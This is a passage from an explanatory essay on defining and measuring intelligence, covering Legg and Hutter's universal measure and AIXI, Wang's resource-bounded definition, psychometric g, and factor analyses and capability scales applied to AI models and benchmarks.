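In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this measure, which he called AIXI, combining "AI" with the Greek letter xi. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in, and weights each by its simplicity. It then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted what it observes. Before each move, it works out what every hypothesis implies about every possible future, including its own later choices, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

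Nobody can build AIXI, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and K is not computable. The intelligence measure is uncomputable for the same reason. To be certain of a string's K, one would have to know that no shorter program prints it, but some shorter programs keep running, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. One can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever knowing that the latest is the shortest. Even if K were known, AIXI's calculations would take far too long to carry out. Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but the definition still makes clear what practical tests are meant to detect.

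By 2007, there were several proofs that AIXI was optimal in one sense or another. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how little those proofs guarantee. They proved that an unlucky choice of reference machine, which determines the agent's prior (the set of weights it starts with), can ruin AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's main construction begins with any fixed computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then design a machine that gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI therefore expects very little reward from any departure. While it follows the policy, it gets no evidence against this belief, because only a departure could provide it. It will depart only if the reward it expects from following the policy is already close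 to zero. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary machine. If the measure uses the bad machine instead, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective". They also show that an older claim in AIXI's favour, that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another, holds for every agent, because for any agent there are environments that reward exactly the choices it makes.

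The choice of reference machine matters much less for pure prediction. If a forecaster uses the same kind of weights on a sequence that follows a fixed rule, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, because the next symbol reveals the right answer whatever the forecast was. An agent sees only the results of the action it took, so more exploration would help. Leike and Hutter cite a modified agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine, but it must try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

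The proofs rely on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines imitate one another, and the equations had no solution. Requiring that the chosen machine can imitate an ordinary one with few extra bits is not enough either. A machine whose dogma holds until expected reward falls below one in a thousand needs only about ten extra bits to do this. The equation for intelligence is exact once someone has chosen the machine, but choosing it means deciding which environments matter most.

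### Stored answers

The 2015 proofs are also relevant to the claim that working with knowledge matters more than storing it. Leike and Hutter show that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a table and then doing anything at all. If the table is long enough, the rewards after it runs out add almost nothing to the score. An agent can therefore rank near the top without doing any reasoning.

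Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of result. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply. Legg and Hutter answered that if an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their equation therefore covers only the part of the longer definition that concerns results, not how the agent achieves them.

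The practical objection to the table is its size. If the environment can send any of ten different signals in each round, a table for 20 rounds needs about 100 billion billion entries. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, says that an hour's walk through a city also involves far too many combinations of events for anyone to store the right responses beforehand.

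*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it. For example, a system designed for driving would drive better than AIXI while AIXI was still learning about roads, but it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Tests that people can actually run

Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the measure by sampling. An examiner generates random programs that describe environments, tests the agent in each environment and combines the scores. If the examiner picks each program's bits by coin toss, short programs come up more often, in the proportion the equation requires, so a plain average of the scores is enough.

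Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working version of the measure using random programs on a simple reference machine. It ranked artificial agents in an order that matched what researchers already believed about them. Agreement with existing beliefs is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, and the order might change on another machine.

In an older approach, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, test-takers supply the missing letter in a sequence. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable variant that also accounts for a program's running time. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, because the solver has to separate two interleaved series (a, z, y, x and a, c, e) to find the next letter, g. In every item, the intended answer follows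 from a much simpler rule than any alternative does, so the choice of reference machine matters less.

People who took the C-test got plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main complaint was that nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a newer C-test that uses large language models as its reference.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which deals with the energy cost of intelligence, replaces the infinite sum with a finite set of tasks. It scores each task from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight for difficulty and adds up the results. This total can be computed, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights, which Kolmogorov complexity was supposed to make unnecessary.

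### Bacteria, bored children and rewards

Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. Chen's viruses and tardigrades raise the same problem for the verbal definition. The equation handles this problem rather well because agent and environment exchange only symbols. An agent succeeds by learning which actions bring reward, and a thick shell or the ability to survive freezing doesn't help with a task such as betting on biased coins. Bacteria do swim towards food, which might give them a very small score, but that is acceptable if intelligence is a matter of degree.

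A harder case is a child who could solve a puzzle but doesn't care to. V is the reward that an agent collects, and this child collects none. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with no wish to act may be intelligent in some abstract sense, but that nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. An examiner could also look for a prize that the child wants.

The theory's equation measures an agent's performance, which reflects its capacity only if we assume that the agent is trying to get the reward. Leike and Hutter mention AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that plans just as thoroughly as AIXI but tries to collect as little reward as possible. The twin ranks at the very bottom under the equation, even though getting the lowest score takes exactly as much skill as getting the highest, and inverting the rewards would turn one agent into the other.

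It may also seem odd to make the goal part of the environment, since the pain of touching a hot stove, for example, arises in the person who touches it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate theory would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They left the goal in the environment for simplicity. Giving the agent full control of its rewards would have been worse, because the perfect agent would award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

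The simplification does little harm in a chess tournament, where the rules define winning. It matters more for Chen's player who gives up points for a more enjoyable game, because the score doesn't measure her enjoyment.

### Wang's objection about unlimited resources

AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every possibility before each move. Wang objects that people don't usually call an exhaustive search for the best option intelligent. He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. He instead defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

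Wang defines the shortage by three conditions. The system is finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning nobody has restricted in advance what it may have to deal with. A nurse on a night shift meets all three. She can't be in two rooms at once, alarms go off while she is busy, and the next patient may have something she has never seen. The hospital's payroll program meets only the first, because it does a known job when someone asks it to.

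These conditions are stricter than the "bounded rationality" of Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited time and information. A system with limited resources could still cope by accepting only tasks it could finish, but Wang's definition rules that out.

He designed a program, NARS, to work under these conditions. It divides its time among tasks according to their priority and builds each solution from small inference steps, rather than following a fixed procedure for each type of problem. At each step it uses whichever relevant beliefs are available from its experience at the time. If someone asks the same question twice, the program may reason differently and reach a different answer because its experience has changed in between.

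Legg and Hutter consider a resource limit in the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real agent has limits anyway. It is wrong if someone could discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. If a rat learned and solved problems as well as a person, nobody would think it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, meaning how much intelligence an agent gets from a given amount of computing, as a separate and important question.

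The equation already accounts for part of Wang's shortage. An agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in and may lose reward while it finds out, so quick learners tend to score higher. But the equation ignores how long an agent takes to choose each move. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change while the agent is deciding, so an agent that takes a century over each move can score as well as one that takes a second. The example of the rat shows that brain size shouldn't count, but it doesn't show that time shouldn't. Wang seems right to count time, at least as the word "intelligence" is ordinarily used. Most of the experts surveyed in 1984 thought mental speed was important.

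Wang also argues, less convincingly, that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, an agent's actions can change its rewards but can't change the environment. In the playground example, though, climbing puts the agent at the top of the slide, which changes what its next action will do. Only the rule by which the environment responds stays the same. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition and doesn't claim it is wrong. He thinks AIXI and NARS address fundamentally different problems.

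Thórisson considers Wang's definition the most important one so far but finds the word "adaptation" too loose, since sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt through evolution. He proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the agent or somebody else can add arbitrary conditions, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Evolution can't be given such conditions. His amendment also brings goals back into the definition, because in his view a goal constrains which results are acceptable.

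### Repairs and replacements since 2025

Some recent work uses the measure as a yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, places human-level AI and superintelligence on Legg and Hutter's scale, with AIXI as the endpoint. Because the scale is continuous, the paper doesn't need to define exactly where either begins. This helps organise ideas, but it doesn't show which of two existing systems is more intelligent.

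Other researchers are trying to adapt AIXI to agents that are part of their environment. In the original theory, the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges symbols with it, but a real program runs on a computer that the environment can damage or alter. Other agents are also a problem. AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself, so a world that contains a second AIXI may not be among its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) aims to describe mathematically what goes wrong when the agent is part of its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework for several agents that learn alongside one another, and repeats the warning that AIXI with a bad prior may never learn to act optimally.

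Legg and Hutter's measure could also be a special case of a more general definition. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats intelligence as producing new examples of a concept from given ones, with a judge to decide how close the new examples come. In Legg and Hutter's version, the concept is behaviour that earns the most reward, and the reward signal acts as the judge.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure called intelligence density. It argues that people already estimate this informally when they rule out rocks and rivers, look for many different correct responses across situations, and discount answers that only rephrase earlier ones. The paper offers the measure as a reply to the "stochastic parrot" objection, arguing that answers that fit their context and are independent of one another are the opposite of recombined text. Formally, two answers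 are independent if knowing one would not shorten the shortest program that produces the other. This test again relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which an examiner would have to estimate.

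## Correlations between tests in people and machines

Legg and Hutter's equation gives every agent a single number, even if the agent's success in one environment doesn't predict its success in another. To check whether success in one task predicts success in others for real agents, researchers give the same set of tests to many people, animals or AI models and see whether those that do well on one test also do well on the rest. This pattern nearly always appears in people, and it is even stronger in language models. Its cause is much less certain and may differ between people and machines.

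### Extracting a factor by hand

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means each extra point on one test goes with a fixed increase on the other, and 0 means there is no such trend. The correlations Spearman found were all positive, and he proposed that one underlying quantity explained them, which he called g, for general intelligence.

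Suppose a school tests its pupils on number puzzles, vocabulary and mazes, and finds that puzzles correlate 0.56 with vocabulary and 0.48 with mazes, and that vocabulary correlates 0.42 with mazes. A test's loading is its correlation with the underlying factor. If the tests have only this factor in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings.

That is enough to work out all three. Multiplying the two correlations that involve puzzles and dividing by the third cancels out the other loadings, leaving the square of the loading for puzzles:

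0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

The loading for puzzles is therefore 0.8. Dividing 0.56 by 0.8 gives 0.7 for vocabulary, and dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for mazes. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for puzzles, 49% for vocabulary and 36% for mazes. The remaining variation between pupils, about half on average, comes from luck and from abilities that only one of the tests requires.

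It takes a fourth test to show that one factor is enough, because three tests give three equations with three unknowns, which usually have a solution. If a memory test correlates 0.40 with puzzles, its loading has to be 0.5, so it should correlate 0.35 with vocabulary and 0.30 with mazes. If it actually correlates 0.60 with vocabulary, those two tests share something beyond the first factor, and the researcher needs a second one.

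In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer reports that one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test batteries. That figure comes from principal component analysis, a related method that gives higher percentages because it doesn't separate what the tests share from what is unique to each. It gives 66% for the school's three tests, and would give 33% even for three completely unrelated tests.

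A factor describes differences between the people tested. If every pupil learned to solve twenty more puzzles, the correlations and loadings wouldn't change. So g reflects the tendency of pupils who are better at puzzles to be better at mazes too, but it doesn't measure how good any of them are.

### Fluid and crystallized ability

In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallized ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes fluid ability as the capacity to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, and crystallized ability as the knowledge and skills people gain from learning and experience. Working out the rule behind an unfamiliar sequence of shapes takes mostly fluid ability, while explaining what "mortgage" means takes mostly crystallized ability.

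In his 1993 survey of decades of factor studies, John Carroll arranged these and other abilities in three layers. In what psychologists now call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, g is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, including fluid and crystallized ability, and below those are many narrow ones, such as associative memory (linking two previously unrelated things). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and notes that most major individual intelligence tests have moved towards it since the late 1990s.

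Fluid ability generally peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while crystallized ability usually keeps growing into middle age and holds up well for years afterwards. A retired solicitor may be slower than her granddaughter at a new kind of puzzle but know far more words. Researchers must account for differences in schooling when they compare generations, but the contrast between the two abilities is large. A single overall score can hide this contrast because a loss in one ability may offset a gain in the other.

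The distinction between fluid and crystallized ability resembles the claim that working with knowledge matters more than storing it, but the correlations don't show whether that claim is true. The two abilities correlate, and one natural explanation is that people who reason well also learn more from the same lessons.

No single test measures fluid ability perfectly. Researchers often use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. But even a test with a loading of 0.8 on fluid ability leaves 36% of the variation in its scores unexplained. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* criticises the reliance on one figural test. It also questions whether a general intelligence test should exclude language, since nearly everyone has it.

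### One factor without one cause

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that test scores could correlate positively without any general ability. On his account, known as sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same elements.

The school's results fit this account exactly. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important elements, and a pupil who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Puzzles use 6,400 of them, vocabulary 4,900 and mazes 3,600, all picked at random. Puzzles and vocabulary will then share about 3,136 elements. Dividing that number by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, which is 5,600, gives a correlation of 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 for puzzles and mazes and 0.42 for vocabulary and mazes. So the loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are just as consistent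 with thousands of unrelated causes as with one.

Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, attributes the correlations to mental processes that tests share. Nearly every test requires people to control their attention and keep information in mind, so someone who is poor at this will lose marks on tests of all kinds. According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who reads easily picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation of fractions.

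Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which all of these theories accept, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Without that claim, g is like a stock market index, which summarizes share prices but doesn't cause them to change.

Those who think g is more than an index point out that different batteries of tests give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and that g predicts education, health and performance at work. Arthur Jensen suggested that the single cause might be the speed or efficiency of the brain, and others have pointed to a network linking its frontal and parietal regions.

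The first reply is weaker than it looks, because sampling theory makes the same prediction. Two batteries of a dozen varied tests would each draw on nearly all of the 10,000 elements, so their totals would almost match. An index can also predict success at work without reflecting a single cause. The biological proposals are more promising, because they name something that researchers could measure separately. If differences in it accounted for most of the correlations between tests, that would be strong evidence for a single cause.

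The definition of intelligence as success across circumstances doesn't depend on why test scores correlate. It is more useful if reasoning, planning and learning tend to go together, but they could do so for any of these reasons. The reason would matter to a teacher who wanted to know whether practising mazes helps with vocabulary. If g is a single cause, the practice should help only if it changes that cause. On Thomson's account, it should help only as far as the two tests share elements. On the mutualist account, the benefit could spread to vocabulary over several years.

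### Capability and generality

A g score estimates where a person stands relative to other people. Someone can get a high score without having evenly spread abilities, by being outstanding at some tests and mediocre at others. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo, Bao Sheng Loe and colleagues proposed measuring capability and generality separately, using only one agent's results.

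Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that each get 15 out of 24 questions right. The first gets some marks on all six tasks but gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones. The second does well on all the easy questions but completely fails the two hardest tasks. The researchers consider the second agent more general, although the first gets marks on more tasks, because an agent with limited resources can't do everything, and the fairest test is whether it can do everything up to some level of difficulty.

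The method plots the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. A second quantity, spread, is zero if the agent solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and grows as its successes shift towards harder tasks. Generality is 1 divided by spread. If h is difficulty and ψ(h) is the share of tasks solved at that difficulty:

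Capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

In the following invented example, difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and all four agents have a capability of 5.

| Agent | Tasks it solves | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 0 | Infinite |
| B | All up to 4, half from 4 to 6, none above | 1 | 1 |
| C | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 0.2 |
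| D | None up to 5, all above | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If each level had the same number of tasks, the four agents would have the same average score, but they would be very different to work with. An employer could predict whether A would manage a job from its difficulty alone. C might fail even the simplest job, perhaps because half of the jobs involve a subject C knows nothing about.

The researchers applied their measure to 496 people who each attempted 23 mazes. In a factor analysis, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation, yet some people were very general by the new measure. About 13% of the participants did relatively worse on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

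They also reused results from the C-test, the letter-sequence test based on a form of Kolmogorov complexity. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic patterns in the letters scored very well but were less general than most people, because they failed easy sequences with a different kind of pattern. The measure therefore distinguishes a specialist program from a person in the same way the definition does.

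Its main weakness is that someone has to decide how difficult each task is, just as someone has to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's equation. One experiment compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. A neural network was the most capable when the researchers measured difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to other species. When they instead counted the conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a much simpler method, a linear discriminant, came first.

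### Mice and rats

Some animals also seem to have a general factor. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues reported one in mice. They gave the animals several learning tasks, and mice that learned one quickly tended to learn the others quickly too. Mice have no language or schooling, so this result suggests that neither is necessary for the correlations. It doesn't show whether the mice had one general ability or several overlapping ones, because Thomson's argument also applies to mice.

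Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list three common limitations of animal studies: the samples are small, the tasks cover few kinds of situation, and researchers leave out very easy and very hard tasks so that individual differences show up. Without those tasks, researchers cannot see whether an animal can reliably do everything below a certain difficulty.

One analysis used data from an existing experiment on ten rats. In each trial, a rat had to tell a new smell from ones it had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Most of the rats did about as well with many smells to remember as with few. If the number of smells determined how hard a trial was, they should have succeeded reliably at first and failed more as the number grew. Their generality was therefore low, and a rat's overall score did little to predict which trials it would get right. The rats may have been specialists, but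 the number of smells may also be a poor measure of difficulty for a rat.

### Common factors across AI models

AI researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and can apply factor analysis to the scores by treating each model as a test-taker. In an early attempt in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues used 29 models and identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between the tasks in that study was 0.56.

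In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.73 and one general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation. They report that this factor was stronger than the one usually found in people. They suggest that this is partly because a program doesn't get tired or lose concentration, and partly because their benchmarks were more alike than the tests in a full human battery. Because of this similarity and the lack of spatial tests, they preferred to call the factor artificial general achievement rather than artificial general intelligence.

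*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result in a larger set of newer models. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this as evidence of a general capability but also as a fault in the benchmarks, since ten tests that nearly all measure the same thing provide little more information than one.

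Epoch AI, a research institute, has used the pattern to build a single scale. Benchmarks quickly become too easy for the best models, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few useful tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the institute links benchmarks through models tested on several of them, estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index put GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, a record-setting model from June 2026, at 162, with a margin of a few points either way.

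Epoch AI chose where the index's scale begins and how large a point is, so the gap between 126 and 162 doesn't mean that the later model is 29% more capable. Epoch AI therefore publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows a model's expected score at each point on the index.

#### What the factor can mean

If AI developers improved every ability a little each year through separate projects, later models would beat earlier ones on every benchmark, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though the abilities were unrelated. Real models also improve over time, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch AI reports a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that including models from many years raises such figures.

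Krakauer estimated how much of the factor is due to release dates. He used the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, science and coding. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, it still accounted for 77%. So models that are ahead of their time on one benchmark tend to be ahead on the others, too. This is harder to explain by release dates, although a company with more money and data could improve its models on every benchmark at once.

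Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as companies have built models specialised in reasoning. When he split the models into periods, the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% from September 2024 onward. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. When he instead added models one by one, the share stayed above 90%.

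He also notes that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign that models trade some abilities for others. But when five tests have nearly equal loadings, removing the first component makes the remaining correlations average roughly −0.25, whether or not models make such trades. The differences between pairs are better evidence. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science questions, and coding with school arithmetic, while arithmetic and advanced science correlate at −0.80. This suggests at least two groups of abilities below the general one.

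Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found weaker evidence of the same thing. Across a wide range of benchmarks, the first component accounted for about half the variation. The second, barely distinguishable from chance, was higher in models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

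The article describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same under either explanation. The second component slightly favours the contingent one, since it seems to reflect what one company chose to work on. According to the article, heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent explanation.

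The difference matters for the definition because a model should cope with tasks that nobody trained it for in the deep world, but struggle with them in the contingent world. The obvious experiment is to test models on something unusual and see whether the general factor predicts their scores. Epoch AI points out that this is difficult in practice because outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for them.

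Even the number of factors depends on which models and tests the researcher uses. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, compares Burnell's three factors with Ilić's one and Epoch AI's two. It argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists have spent decades making their tests varied, but that AI has neither advantage. New models appear every few months, and once all of them have an ability, it drops out of the analysis because it no longer separates one model from another. The analysis also misses any ability that they all lack.

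*AI Cartography* (2026) sets up the comparison more formally by fitting rival models to the answers. These range from a model in which each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability to one in which a single factor explains everything the answers have in common. Comparing their fit can show which model better describes the present benchmarks, but a single factor could fit well in either of Epoch AI's two worlds.

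### Measuring one model at a time

The ADeLe method starts from the tasks instead of comparing models with one another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They wrote 18 scales for rating questions. Sixteen rate how much a question demands of some ability, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension or knowledge of the natural sciences. The other two rate difficulty that comes from how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. Each scale starts at 0, and each level has a description and three examples.

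An AI model, GPT-4o, then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions whose highest rating is on that scale and find the rating at which the model's success rate drops to 50%. For example, the language model Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

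This measure depends less on the examiner's choice of questions than an average score does. Llama answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly. If an examiner repeated the hardest ones many times, the average would fall below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change. Similarly, adding more chess problems to the test would no longer make a chess program appear highly intelligent. The examiner still has some influence, since somebody has to choose the 18 scales.

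Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering did better at logic, mathematics, learning and abstraction, and understanding other people's minds. A general factor would have hidden this difference. The result is some evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate in machines, because engineers can improve one without improving the other to the same extent.

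A profile of abilities should also predict which questions a model will get right. If a question requires level 4 in an ability and the model is at level 2, it will probably fail, however good it is at everything else. The team trained a predictor for each model on the rated demands and tested it on kinds of task not used in its training. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. These results cover only written questions and models up to OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have since overtaken.

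### Two scorecards based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They break this standard down into ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model from psychology. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, and an examiner scores the system on tasks adapted from human tests.

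| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The first three rows depend heavily on what a system has already learned. They account for two-thirds of GPT-4's points but only half of GPT-5's, because GPT-5 gained more in reasoning than in anything else. Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which includes remembering a story or following a user's preferences over time, so learning from experience was the clearest thing missing from both.

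The weights differ a good deal from what the definition emphasizes. Planning, one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, counts for 1 point out of 100, while general knowledge counts for 10. A system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth.

Adding the points also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would get 90, which sounds close to human, even though a person who could no longer form new memories would have trouble holding down a job or living alone. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5's total would be zero, because at least one of its scores is zero.

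Another problem is that the list comes from studies of how people differ, so it can leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. For example, nearly every adult can spend an afternoon on a job without forgetting what the job was. This ability would hardly show up in a factor analysis of adults, but a machine might be bad at it. The ADeLe Team's point about abilities that all models share applies to people as well.

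Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so the 57% shouldn't be taken to describe the best current systems. The ADeLe Team also objects that the score can't predict how a system will do on a new task because it lacks general scales of difficulty.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a different list of faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which draws on brain imaging and studies of patients as well as psychological tests. Its authors include Ryan Burnell, who found three factors in 2023, and Shane Legg. Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic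 ones.

Every means in the longer definition except symbol manipulation fits clearly into this list of faculties. Knowledge comes under memory and isn't a separate faculty. The list leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of Hendrycks's score, because speed depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

The proposal also calls for a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school to take the same tests as the AI system, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperformed. These percentages would not be combined into a total, so excellent vision couldn't make up for a poor memory. The tests would be private, since a system that had seen the questions in training could score well without having the ability being tested.

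So far this is a plan. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and much of the list has no good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announces a competition to write new tests, identifies the largest gaps as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning and executive functions cover skills that the definition treats as central.

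One milestone in the plan is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, a standard most people would not meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it, because the chance of being in the top half on all ten is 1 in 1,024. Positive correlations between the faculties make the real share higher.

Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including the software, often called a harness, that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model would count as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

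### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

Gopnik objected that general intelligence doesn't exist, because different problems call for different abilities. Positive correlations between tests don't refute her, since Thomson's model of separate elements produces them too. Earlier psychologists such as Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner also complained that g hides the abilities that matter. Krakauer suggests talking about the dimensions of intelligence instead, so that animals and machines can be good at different things without being ranked on a single scale.

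Any ranking of two agents is arbitrary when each is better than the other at something. In the first section's table, none of the four agents beats another in every column, so their order depends entirely on how the columns are weighted.

But if one agent does better than another at everything, the weights make no difference. How often this happens depends on the correlations. If scores at the school that gave tests of puzzles, vocabulary and mazes follow the usual bell curve, then in about 49% of randomly chosen pairs of pupils, one will beat the other on all three tests. The figure would be 25% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. In the remaining pairs, each pupil does better on at least one test, so who did better overall depends on which test one cares about.

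The correlations thus make intelligence more like a quantity, but not exactly one. Adding more tests would leave fewer pairs of pupils in which one does better on every test, and adding more environments to the definition would have the same effect for agents. Generality has the opposite effect, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if two agents are both completely general, the more capable one solves every task the other can solve. One number for each would then be enough to compare them, if everyone agreed on how difficult the tasks were.

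## Experiments with unfamiliar problems

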